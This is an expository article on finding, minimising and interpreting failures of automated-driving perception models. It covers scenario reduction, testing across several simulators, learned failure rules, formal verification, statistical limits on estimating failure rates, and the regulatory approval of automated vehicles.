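In the running example, a rover follows a circuit with 20 recorded points and leaves the track at point 17. The search discards points 18 to 20, then starts the rover at point 9 and later at point 13, and the rover still leaves the track both times. When it starts at point 15, it stays on the track, so the search goes back to point 14 and returns the stretch from point 14 to point 17.

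This method is simpler than ddmin because it only moves the starting point. It needs only about 12 candidates for a test with 4,000 elements, but it can't remove anything from the middle. The result may therefore contain elements that play no part in the failure, so it is not necessarily 1-minimal.

Testing even 12 candidates takes a long time at 30 runs each. One of the lift tests, with 3,769 passengers, took just over six minutes to simulate, so 30 full-length runs would take about three hours. The second algorithm saves time by running each candidate only once at first. If the result is within the normal range of the original failures, it accepts the candidate provisionally and continues. It does the full 30 runs only if the failure doesn't appear or when it reaches a final result, and it returns to an earlier candidate if the check fails.

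The third algorithm also uses knowledge of the surroundings. In the lift system, it looks for the last moment before the failure when every lift was standing still and tries starting the test from there. Such a moment is easy to recreate because no lift is halfway between floors.

The study ran each algorithm ten times on six lift tests and three rover circuits, for a total of 270 reductions. The lift simulator was deterministic, but the software that assigned lifts to passengers made random choices. The rover's controller was deterministic by design, but its simulator, camera timing and internal communication varied. A neural network steered the rover directly from camera images, so this part of the study is closer to driving perception than the lift tests are, although the rover is a small robot on a model circuit.

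The second algorithm had a lower median running time than the basic one on all nine tests, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. It also shortened the tests more, and that difference was significant on five. The third algorithm brought little further benefit. It shortened one lift test significantly more than the second algorithm did, took about 43 minutes longer on another, and made no significant difference on the rover, which rarely comes to a clear standstill.

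The reduced tests were also more reliable than the originals. For the second algorithm, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the rover circuits and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that random variations have more time to build up in a long run, and that cutting the irrelevant part removes them.

This explanation is plausible, but two features of the method probably also contribute. The search rejects any candidate that reproduces the failure significantly less often than the original, so the failure rate can easily rise during the search but can't fall far. The shortened rover test also places the robot at an exact position and heading. In the original test, the robot had to drive there and may have arrived slightly differently each time.

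An engineer who wants to repair the failure will find a test that fails every time easier to work with, whichever explanation is right. But the reduced test's failure rate shouldn't be mistaken for the full scenario's. If the rover reaches a particular position in one run out of five and always leaves the track from there, a test that starts at that position fails 100% of the time, while a test of the full circuit fails 20% of the time.

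### Changing the simulator

Repeated runs in one simulator show how results vary, but they can't reveal an error that the simulator makes every time. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) looked for such errors in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* by running the same tests in different simulators. They used the Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG simulators to test DAVE-2, a neural network from Nvidia that steers a car along its lane using camera images.

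One test was a 70-metre road with three bends. With the same network and road shape, the car stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. If an engineer had found and reduced this failure in Donkey, the result might have been a single bend where the car stays in its lane in Udacity.

Sorokin and colleagues call a failure valid if it occurs in every simulator, and they treat valid failures as real defects in the driving system. When they searched in a single simulator, on average only 47% of the failures they found were valid. Their method, MultiSim, runs each test in two simulators during the search and favours tests that give the same result in both. This raised the average to 70%. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results, reached 65%.

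MultiSim generates failing tests and does not reduce them, but the 47% figure is relevant to reduction in a single simulator, because more than half of the failures found in one simulator did not occur in all three. Reduction could make the problem worse, because the search keeps any deletion that preserves the failure, even if the failure now depends on a quirk of the simulator's physics or graphics. An engineer can check for this by running the final scenario in a second simulator, which takes far fewer runs than repeating the search there.

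Agreement between simulators is still weaker evidence than a failure on a real road. All three may draw shadows or wet asphalt in a similarly unrealistic way, which could make a camera-based model fail in all of them. The tests also contained only roads and bends, so they don't show how often failures involving pedestrians or other traffic would carry over between simulators.

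## Can one minimal failure support a claim about many inputs?

Suppose an engineer has reduced a scene to a pedestrian and a delivery van, and the model still misses the pedestrian. The reduced scene is a counterexample, a single input that disproves a claim about all inputs in a set. Here, the claim is that the model detects every pedestrian within 30 metres. The counterexample doesn't show how many other scenes cause the same failure.

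An engineer can try to find out whether one minimal failure supports a claim about many inputs by varying the scene and describing the conditions under which the model usually fails. Alternatively, the engineer can take an image the model handles correctly and try to prove that no change below a certain size makes the model fail.

### Learning a rule from failing and passing scenes

In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) looked for such conditions for SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects objects for automated cars. They drew random values for scene features such as the weather, the time of day, and each car's model, colour, position and heading, then used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to turn each set of values into an image. A program compared SqueezeDet's boxes with the true ones and labelled each image correct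 or incorrect.

For each of four traffic situations, the researchers generated 950 images for learning rules and another 950 for testing them. One learning method, a decision tree, repeatedly splits the whole set of scenes by feature values to separate failures from correct detections. The other, called anchors, starts from one image and looks for a few feature values that are enough to predict the same result while the other features vary.

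Like a minimised failure, an anchor leaves out conditions that the failure doesn't need. But ddmin deletes the irrelevant parts, whereas an anchor lets them vary, so it describes many complete scenes. To save simulator runs, Kim and colleagues searched for anchors using a surrogate that predicted from the features whether SqueezeDet would fail.

They then generated 500 new images that satisfied each failure rule. The table shows the best rule for each situation in shortened form.

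| Situation | Conditions in the rule | Failure rate without the rule | Failure rate inside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car juts out from a traffic island | One particular car model, closer than about 9 metres | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hides another at a T-junction | After 7:30, any weather except "neutral", hiding car closer than 11.3 metres | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merge with the sun rising ahead | "Neutral" weather, before 8:00, limits on one car's heading and another's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
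| Four cars, one of them cutting in | Three particular car models, limits on two cars' colours | 10.4% | 57.3% |

In new images that followed the rules, the failure rate was between 1.6 and 5.5 times as high as without any rule. These figures slightly overstate the effect, because each comes from the best of four rules compared on those images. In the four-car situation, one of the other rules gave a failure rate of 9.9%, no higher than without any rule.

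A rule is more informative than a counterexample because it predicts outcomes in scenes that nobody has generated yet. It can also correct wrong guesses about where a detector fails. In the traffic-island scenes, SqueezeDet failed mostly on close cars, though engineers might expect it to struggle with distant ones.

However, most failures may lie outside the rule. By default, the traffic-island scenes use 14 car models with equal probability, so at most one scene in 14 satisfies the rule. Even if the perception model fails on 87.2% of those scenes, they account for less than a fifth of all failures in that situation. Kim and colleagues report that their failure rules had very low recall on the test images, sometimes zero. They also state that the traffic-island rule covers 69% of the original feature space, which is hard to reconcile with a condition only one car model in 14 meets.

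The rules also depend on the oracle. Kim and colleagues used the F1 score, which penalises both missed and phantom cars, and counted an image as correct if the score was above 0.8. A model that misses one car in the four-car situation and makes no other mistake scores 0.86, so the oracle would accept the image even if the missed car was the one cutting in.

Two features of the set-up limit the results further. The camera had a fixed position and heading in each situation, so each rule applies to only one spot on the game's map. The game also added pedestrians that the researchers had not requested, and SqueezeDet often misclassified them as cars. The rules could not include these pedestrians because the game's data left them out.

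### Starting from real photos

Kim and colleagues worked with simulated failures from the start. The SEDE method, from Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, begins with failures on real photos. The photos show people's faces rather than roads. Two of the networks classify the direction of a person's head, and a third locates points such as the corners of the eyes, which a car could use to detect a drowsy driver. SEDE works as follows:

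1. Collect the real photos on which the network fails, and group those in which similar neurons contributed to the output.
2. For each group, search a simulator for varied images that resemble the group. Then search for failing images close to these, and for a passing image close to each failing one.
3. Learn rules that separate the failing images from the passing ones by the simulator's settings, such as the angle of the head and the position of the lamp.

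One rule might be that the network fails when the head is turned more than 50 degrees. Pairs of similar images, one failing and one passing, help locate that boundary precisely.

Fahmy and colleagues tested the rules for each group on 500 new simulated images. The table converts their accuracy figures into failure rates.

| Network | Groups | Failure rate on random simulated images | Failure rates inside the rules |
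|---|---|---|---|
| Head direction, simple simulator | 7 | 13.0% | 20.2–93.8% |
| Head direction, detailed simulator | 10 | 14.8% | 33.4–66.0% |
| Facial points, simple simulator | 9 | 56.8% | 60.8–98.0% |

The increase was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 groups, but these rates apply only to simulated images. On real photos, the two head-direction networks failed more often than in simulation (almost half the time), and the facial-points network failed less often (20% of the time).

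The rules still captured something about the real failures. When Fahmy and colleagues retrained the networks with simulated images that matched the rules, accuracy on real photos rose by 4.5, 18.7 and 6.1 percentage points, in the order of the table. Retraining with the same number of random simulated images changed accuracy by −7.3, +4.5 and −2.7 points. The test photos for the head-direction networks all showed one person, so those two results may not hold for other drivers.

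A rule can only include features that the simulator can vary. The researchers set aside five of the 31 original groups because the searches did not find suitable images. One of those groups probably depended on jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. A road simulator that could not draw dirty lenses or reflections in shop windows would have the same problem with failures that depend on them.

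Fahmy and colleagues expect engineers to estimate how often a rule's conditions occur in practice, as part of the risk assessment in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. SEDE does not provide that estimate because it searches for failures instead of sampling ordinary driving.

### Varying one failing scenario

A tester with only one failing scenario can change parts of it and see whether the same failure returns. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) automated this for Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They started with 30 scenarios in which the car collided with something, ran a red light, left its lane or got stuck.

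A language model uses the scenario and its recording to describe the apparent cause, such as another road user blocking the route and the car not slowing down enough. It then generates variants with different road users, routes or weather that should keep this cause. Fixed rules convert the variants into scenario files, which the simulator runs.

For the main comparison, six language models each produced one variant of every scenario. Of these 180 variants, 94 led to a violation, but only 65 (36%) clearly preserved the original cause, and another 34 partly preserved it. Since 29 of the violations did not clearly have the original cause, failure slippage is a problem when testers vary a scenario as well as when they reduce one.

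Cao and colleagues also gave the same language models only a summary of each scenario and the type of failure. This simpler method clearly preserved the cause in 53 of 180 variants, compared with 65 for Bug2Scenario, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.104). When partly preserved causes also counted, Bug2Scenario was significantly better, with 99 variants compared with 80. In collision scenarios, however, Bug2Scenario clearly preserved the cause in only 11% of variants, compared with 15% for the simpler method.

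The variants came from language models, not from a sample of ordinary traffic, so the 36% is not the probability that a similar scenario would fail. A variant may also fail to reproduce the original failure for reasons unrelated to the driving software. In 78 cases, the run was incomplete or showed no violation, and eight more variants were invalid or crashed. The count also depends on the judgement of two doctoral students who reviewed the videos and recordings. The causes they checked could lie anywhere in the driving system, including the planner.

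The preserved variants are most useful after a repair. If a developer changes the software and the original collision disappears, rerunning the variants can show whether the repair works beyond that one scene.

### The smallest change that breaks a correct prediction

Rules and variants show where a model tends to fail, but they do not prove that it works anywhere. For a proof, an engineer can start with an image x that the model handles correctly and define d(x) as the smallest δ for which changing each pixel by at most δ can make the model fail. Other measures of change are possible, such as the number of deleted LiDAR points, which Wicker and Kwiatkowska used.

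An attack searches for a changed image on which the model fails. If it finds one with a change of 15 brightness levels, d(x) is at most 15, but a smaller change may also cause a failure. If the attack finds no such image, one may still exist.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle the question by proof. As *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) explains, it takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of the unwanted outputs, then either reports a counterexample in that range or reports that none exists. A complete verifier always reaches one of these answers if it has enough time. An engineer can narrow down d(x) by checking a larger range after each proof and a smaller one after each counterexample.

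In an invented example, a tiny model receives only two brightness values, w = 80 for a wall and p = 50 for a pedestrian in front of it. Like many neural networks, it uses the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The model calculates

score = ReLU(w − p) − ½ ReLU(w − 60)

and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 5. For the original values, the score is 30 − 10 = 20, so the model detects the pedestrian.

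An attack that only brightens the pedestrian succeeds at p = 65, where the score is 15 − 10 = 5. This is a change of 15, so d(x) is at most 15.

A simple verifier finds the worst value of each ReLU separately. If each brightness can change by up to δ, the first ReLU is at least 30 − 2δ and the second is at most 20 + δ. The score is then at least 20 − 2.5δ, which is above 5 when δ is less than 6. This proves that changes smaller than 6 are harmless, but not whether changes between 6 and 15 are. The calculation is too cautious because it uses the darkest possible wall in one ReLU and the brightest in the other.

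The verifier can get a tighter limit on the score by splitting the range of wall values. For δ = 8, the simple calculation only shows that the score is at least 0. If the verifier treats 72–76, 76–80 and 80–88 separately, the lower limits are 6, 8 and 8. All are above 5, so no change of up to 8 makes the model miss the pedestrian.

We can find the exact answer by checking which ReLUs are positive. Both are positive for any change of up to 10, so the formula simplifies to 30 + w/2 − p. The worst change of size δ darkens the wall by δ and brightens the pedestrian by δ, which gives a score of 20 − 1.5δ. The score reaches 5 when δ = 10, at w = 70 and p = 60. So d(x) is exactly 10, and every smaller change is harmless.

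### How this differs from a 1-minimal failure

Both ideas involve a minimum, but they support different claims. A 1-minimal result describes only the failing input and a few reduced versions of it, so it can't show whether the model would still miss the pedestrian if the van were even slightly brighter.

By contrast, the proof in the example covers every pair of brightness values within the range, so the engineer doesn't have to test any of them individually. There are 361 such pairs if the values are whole numbers and each changes by at most 9.

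The proof has to start from a correct prediction, so it can't turn an unrepaired failure into a claim of safety. But once the retrained model detects the pedestrian in the original photo, a verifier could check whether it still does so under small changes to that photo. If it does, the one counterexample would have led to a guarantee about a set of images, though a very narrow set.

### How far verification has come

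A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of positive and zero outputs. Verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by computing bounds that cover many at once, but large networks are still difficult to verify.

Developers compare these tools each year at a competition called VNN-COMP. Seven tools completed the 2025 event, which had 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The image problems included CIFAR-100, whose photos measure 32 × 32 pixels, and TinyImageNet, whose photos measure 64 × 64. Another set used VGG-16, a large image classifier from 2014. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, entered every set and can also handle transformers.

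A problem set may include problems that no tool has solved, and a driving detector is harder to verify than these classifiers. It usually processes larger images and reports many boxes instead of one label, so a proof would have to cover both the existence and the position of each box. Kaulen and colleagues describe neural network verification as an open problem despite years of work. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, state that the latest event again compared tools by their speed and the size of problem they can handle.

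One of the 2025 tools, NNV, includes a method that scales better to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. It therefore lacks the main advantage of a proof, which is that it rules out exceptions within the range.

The range may also not match the changes that occur on a road. If a cloud darkens both the wall and the pedestrian by 15 in the example, the score rises to 27.5 and the model still detects the pedestrian, even though the change is larger than d(x). The worst change of 10 darkens one and brightens the other, which ordinary lighting is less likely to do. In a real image, moving the pedestrian by a few pixels can change the brightness of many pixels by far more than any small limit. A proof about small brightness changes would therefore not apply when a pedestrian takes one step, although it would cover noise that a camera would rarely produce.

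Each proof also usually applies to a single image. A typical competition problem consists of one image, a limit on how much the image may change and a time limit. The rules allow six hours for a whole set, so 100 images would have 3.6 minutes each. At that limit, a million images could take almost seven years, while a camera recording 30 frames per second produces that many in about nine hours.

### Errors in the verifiers

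A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it, and developers can make mistakes when programming a verifier's delicate calculations. Elsaleh and Katz examined results from the 2021 competition, in which several verifiers gave contradictory answers or returned incorrect counterexamples.

DelBugV applies delta debugging to errors in neural network verifiers. It keeps the question the same and shrinks the network the verifier analyses. It merges similar neurons and replaces layers of ReLUs with simpler formulas, then runs the faulty verifier and a second one for comparison. If the two still disagree, or the faulty verifier still returns a wrong counterexample, DelBugV keeps the smaller network.

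In 13 cases, this removed an average of 96.8% of the neurons. Eleven of the original networks came from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and shrank from 310 neurons each to between 6 and 13. The largest network shrank from 9,326 neurons to 12. None of the networks was a driving perception model, but a developer can trace a calculation through 12 neurons by hand, whichever network they came from.

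Elsaleh and Katz acknowledge that the reduction can lose the original error. After a change to the network, the faulty verifier might give a correct answer while the second verifier gives a wrong one, and the tool would still record a disagreement. They consider this unlikely because each change is small, and they suggest comparing the faulty verifier with several others.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false claim that no counterexample exists is harder to detect and more dangerous than a wrong counterexample. When tools disagree in the 2025 competition, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a working counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. But if every tool wrongly reports that an image is safe, the organisers have no disagreement to investigate.

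## Can a collection of failures show how often a system fails?

Verifiers can so far prove a network correct only for small changes to single images, so most evidence about perception models still comes from tests. Dijkstra (1970) warned in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. A collection of minimised failures shows that bugs are present, but whether it can also show how often a car will fail depends mainly on how the testers chose their tests.

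### What Dijkstra's remark rules out

Dijkstra's example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It could perform 2⁵⁴ different multiplications, about 18 million billion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers could try only a tiny sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases. Nobody knows in advance which products a computer will need, so Dijkstra wanted every one to be correct, which testing a sample cannot establish.

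The remark doesn't apply when the set of inputs is small enough to test completely, as the online essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Nor does the remark rule out claims about how often a program fails. If the circuit had got a million randomly chosen multiplications right, a tester could claim with 95% confidence that it gets no more than about 3 in a million wrong. That would be useful to know, although as many as 54 billion products could still be wrong.

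Regulators don't usually expect a car to be perfect, so a limit like 3 in a million is closer to what they need. But the claim holds only if the tester picked the multiplications at random, and engineers rarely find failures by random sampling.

### Why failures found by search have no rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of situations the car encountered, including those it handled correctly. A folder of 200 minimised failures provides only the number of failures. The number of tests run by the search that found them can't stand in for the number of situations encountered, because the search is designed to favour situations in which the car is likely to fail.

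*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of failures found depends on the search method. It tested two driving controllers in a two-dimensional motorway simulator. A second car learned by trial and error to make the controller crash, and earned a large reward only for collisions that the controller had enough time to avoid. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates, then varied the starting positions and speeds to find more collisions. In the same number of tests (4,000), this two-step search found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learning car did alone. The controllers hadn't changed, so the higher count reflected a better search rather than a more dangerous controller.

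Minimising the failures removes even more of the information needed for a rate. How often a model misses a pedestrian in front of a van may depend on the light, the street, the weather and the other traffic, which ddmin tries to delete. Suppose one street scene in 1,000 shows a pedestrian in front of a van. If the failure requires both, it could affect anywhere from almost no scenes besides the original photo to one in 1,000, and the reduced image doesn't narrow this range. Engineers should therefore keep the original recording and a note of how they found it.

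### How random sampling and weights restore a rate

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to choose test cases at random from the operational design domain, so that each situation is as common in the tests as it is in driving. For example, a company could pick random moments from its cars' recordings, ask people to label the pedestrians, and count how many the model missed.

To estimate how often a system fails, the tester has to sample from the scenes it will meet in use. Kim and colleagues tested random scenes from a video game, so their failure rates apply to the mix of scenes that their program generated, not to real traffic.

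Random sampling is also inefficient when failures are rare, because most tests pass. Importance sampling avoids this by testing risky situations more often and then correcting for it. Each scene x receives a weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the scene in ordinary driving and q(x) is its probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failing tests, divided by the total number of tests.

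Suppose 10% of a car's driving is at night, but a tester draws 500 of 1,000 scenes from night driving. The model fails in 40 of the 500 night scenes and 5 of the 500 day scenes, a raw failure rate of 4.5%. Each night scene has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each day scene a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The corrected rate is (40 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.8)/1,000, or 1.7%.

This calculation requires three things:

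- The tester must know how common each kind of scene is on the road.
- The tester must know how likely the test method was to choose it.
- The method must have some chance of choosing every scene in which the car could fail. If it never tests tunnels, no weight can correct for failures in tunnels.

Very uneven sampling also makes the estimated failure rate unreliable. If only 1% of the tests took place by day, each daytime test would have a weight of 90, so one extra daytime failure among 1,000 tests would raise the estimate by nine percentage points.

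Most search methods don't meet these requirements. In *Dynasto*, each new test depends on the results of earlier ones, so the probability of choosing a particular scene keeps changing and is hard to calculate. Even if the researchers had recorded that probability, they would still have needed to know how often real drivers brake or change lanes the way the learning car did.

### What a test without failures shows

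Suppose a tester has sampled pedestrians at random and the model has detected all of them. If the model misses a share p of pedestrians, the chance of n detections without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 detections without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be much lower, but this test can't show that. One miss among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

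The trials must also be independent, and camera frames usually aren't. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 consecutive frames last 100 seconds and might show the same three pedestrians throughout. A model that detects someone in one frame will probably detect them in the next, so this test is closer to three trials than to 3,000. With three trials, the upper limit would be 63%.

A miss rate also differs from a crash rate. A car that passes 200 pedestrians a day and fails to detect 1 in 1,000 would miss one every five days, but most of these misses might be harmless. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that loses the vehicle ahead for one frame because of sudden glare. The tracking software will very likely correct the error. Even an uncorrected error may do no harm unless the car is in a dangerous position, such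 as close behind another vehicle on a motorway.

### How many miles it takes

A company can avoid this problem by counting crashes directly, but serious crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive for its safety to be compared with that of human drivers in the United States. The table shows their results at 95% confidence. The last column gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating that the fleet is safer, if its true rate is 20% below the human one.

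| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed if no event occurs | Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | Miles to show that a fleet 20% safer is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The first column of mileages comes from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

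The longer distances also assume that people die during testing. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. If its fleet were only 5% safer than human drivers, the company would have to drive 215 billion miles to show the difference. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate a vehicle's safety before it goes on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

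At the time of the report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. This is close to the 275 million miles in the table, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's comparison also combines fatal crashes with those that caused serious injuries. The human death rate in the table covers all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, whereas Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates and leaves out freeways.

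The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Over 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo's cars were in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for the human benchmark. The rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 94% lower, or 47 fewer crashes than expected from the benchmark, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. Because three is a small number, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, roughly 82% to 99% if the benchmark is right, but even the lower end is a large improvement.

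These are Waymo's own figures, although the company has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA. The benchmark for injury crashes accounts for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day.

In their review of driving scenarios, Zhang and colleagues wrote that miles driven are far from sufficient for reasoning about risk. That now looks too pessimistic for injury crashes in the cities where Waymo already operates, but it is still reasonable for new systems, which have no comparable driving record, and for new conditions. Waymo says the cities in its data have no significant snowfall. In July 2026 the company announced that it would soon start driverless operations in Denver, where its existing mileage is weak evidence about winter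 driving.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between types of crash. In Waymo's data, injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96% below the benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it. Engineers have to look at the individual failures to find out why the reduction is smaller for one type than another.

### From a count of failures to a count of kinds

If engineers minimise 200 failures, many of the results may look alike. For example, 120 might show a pedestrian in front of a van, 50 might show a cyclist beside a hedge, and the rest might fall into a few smaller groups. Engineers can then count the kinds of failure instead of the individual failures, which is more useful for planning repairs.

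Humeniuk and colleagues grouped failures automatically, although they used recordings of whole collisions, not minimised ones. Their method works as follows:

1. Compare the two cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before each collision, and remove near-duplicates.
2. Convert each remaining recording into a list of events, one per time step. One list might record that the other car cuts in, that nothing happens for two steps, that the other car brakes for two steps, and that the cars collide.
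3. Measure the difference between two lists by the number of events that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.
4. Link each failure to those most similar to it, then use an algorithm to find groups with many links between their members.

About 200 distinct failures per controller fell into about 12 patterns. In one pattern, the controller failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down. In another, it followed the other car too closely into a new lane and hit it. The controllers received exact positions and speeds instead of sensor data, so these were failures of decision-making, not perception.

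The count of 12 patterns partly depends on the researchers' choices. They adjusted the grouping until it matched how they had sorted about 100 scenarios by hand into seven groups, and other settings could have produced more or fewer patterns. The measure of difference also counts time steps in which nothing happens, so one extra second of uneventful driving can separate two recordings as much as a change in how the other car behaved.

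Minimised failures should be easier to group because much of the irrelevant detail is gone. But one failing image can have several 1-minimal versions, so two copies of the same failure might end up in different groups. Failure slippage could also put two different failures in the same group.

Even a perfect grouping of failures wouldn't show how common each kind is on the road. The van failure might account for 120 of the 200 cases only because the search started near it and kept finding variations. The number of kinds found also depends on the search, so it shows only the minimum number the system has. For example, Humeniuk and colleagues' two-step method found about 50% more groups than the learning car alone.

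### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

When the tests are a random sample, the same grouping can help estimate how much of the problem the tests have missed. The method is called Good-Turing estimation, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If N random tests reveal n₁ kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is approximately

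n₁ / N.

Suppose a company samples 10,000 drives at random and finds 50 failures. One kind occurs in 30 drives, another in 14, and six others in one drive each. The overall failure rate is about 0.5%, and the chance that the next drive shows a new kind of failure is about 6/10,000, or 0.06%.

This works because a drive picked at random from the 10,000 can be treated as the next drive after the other 9,999. It has a new kind of failure only if it is one of the six drives with a unique failure. The probability of picking one of those is 6 in 10,000.

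If the chance is 0.06%, a fleet that makes 100,000 drives a week would average about 60 drives a week that show a kind of failure missing from the company's list. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only six observations, and random variation in a count that small puts the plausible range at roughly 0.02% to 0.13%. It also doesn't measure how serious the new failures would be.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. The drives must be independent and come from the same mix of conditions as future drives, and the software must stay the same. The oracle also has to detect every failure, and the engineers need a consistent way to decide which failures are of the same kind.

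Grouping can easily distort the result. The algorithm in *Dynasto* assigns every failure to a group, so a unique failure would usually be grouped with others. If that happened to all six unique failures in the example, n₁ would be zero and the estimate would wrongly suggest that the company had nothing left to discover.

Testing by search breaks the first assumption, which can make the estimate too low or too high. A search that returns to situations where it has already caused a collision finds the same kinds of failure repeatedly, so few kinds appear only once and the estimate is too low. A search that avoids repetition has the opposite effect. The genetic algorithm in *Dynasto* rejects starting conditions almost identical to earlier ones, and the researchers also remove near-duplicate failures before grouping them. A common kind of failure could then appear only once, which would make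 the estimate too high.

Engineers might still use n₁/N as a rough guide to whether a search is running out of new failures, but it would not indicate the chance of a new failure on the road.

### What a repaired case proves when it passes

After finding a failure, engineers change the software and rerun the failing case. If the test is deterministic, a single pass shows that the new version handles that input. If the result varies between runs, the 3/n rule applies again, but only to this one case. After 30 runs without a failure, the case could still fail up to about 10% of the time.

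After retraining a model, engineers should rerun the original recording and any variants as well as the minimised version, because the model may pass one and still fail another.

Repaired cases can't count as successes in an estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the company repairs all 50 failures from its 10,000 random drives, replays the drives and finds no failures. It can't then use the 3/n rule to claim an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, because the drives are no longer a fair sample. The engineers changed the software until it passed them, and it may have improved only on the cases they worked on. To measure the new failure rate, the company has to sample new drives.

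Retraining a perception model can fix some failures and cause others. When Fahmy and colleagues retrained their networks with random simulated images, two of the three became less accurate on real photos.

Suppose a model misses 100 of 10,000 randomly chosen pedestrians. A retrained version detects 60 of those 100 but misses 40 others that the old version had detected. If the engineers rerun only the 100 failures, they find that the new version detects 60% of them. On the full sample, the number of misses falls only from 100 to 80, and a difference that small could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The 40 new misses may also be more dangerous than the 60 that disappeared, for example if they involve children close to the car.

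A company can detect such changes by running both versions on the same new random sample and examining every case where they disagree. Confirming an improvement from crash records takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock note that as vehicles get better, statistically verifying a change in their performance will take many millions of miles. Engineers may well have changed the software again by then.

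## What can regulators do with a minimised failure?

A company that wants approval for an automated vehicle has to show that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Once the vehicle is on the road, an authority that wants a recall usually has to show that there is a problem. A minimised failure is evidence of a problem, so it is easier to use for enforcement than for approval. In an approval, it is mainly useful for testing the company's claims.

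### What manufacturers must show before approval

In June 2026, government delegates at a United Nations forum that writes common vehicle regulations approved the newest international rules, two texts on automated driving systems. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026. They will adopt it after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

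The other text is a global technical regulation, which each country has to write into its own law. A country that can't do so sends the forum a written explanation, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Both texts are built around a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer has to demonstrate that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but that the texts don't prescribe fixed test procedures. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the drafting group's chairs told delegates that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria.

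Manufacturers therefore have some freedom in choosing their evidence. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets them make the comparison with a human driver in several ways, with no presumption that any one is better, but they must explain their choice. The forum may adopt the full guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

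*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a fixed area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, meaning the overall risk is no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This includes the risk from missed and false detections, even when every part of the vehicle is working as designed.

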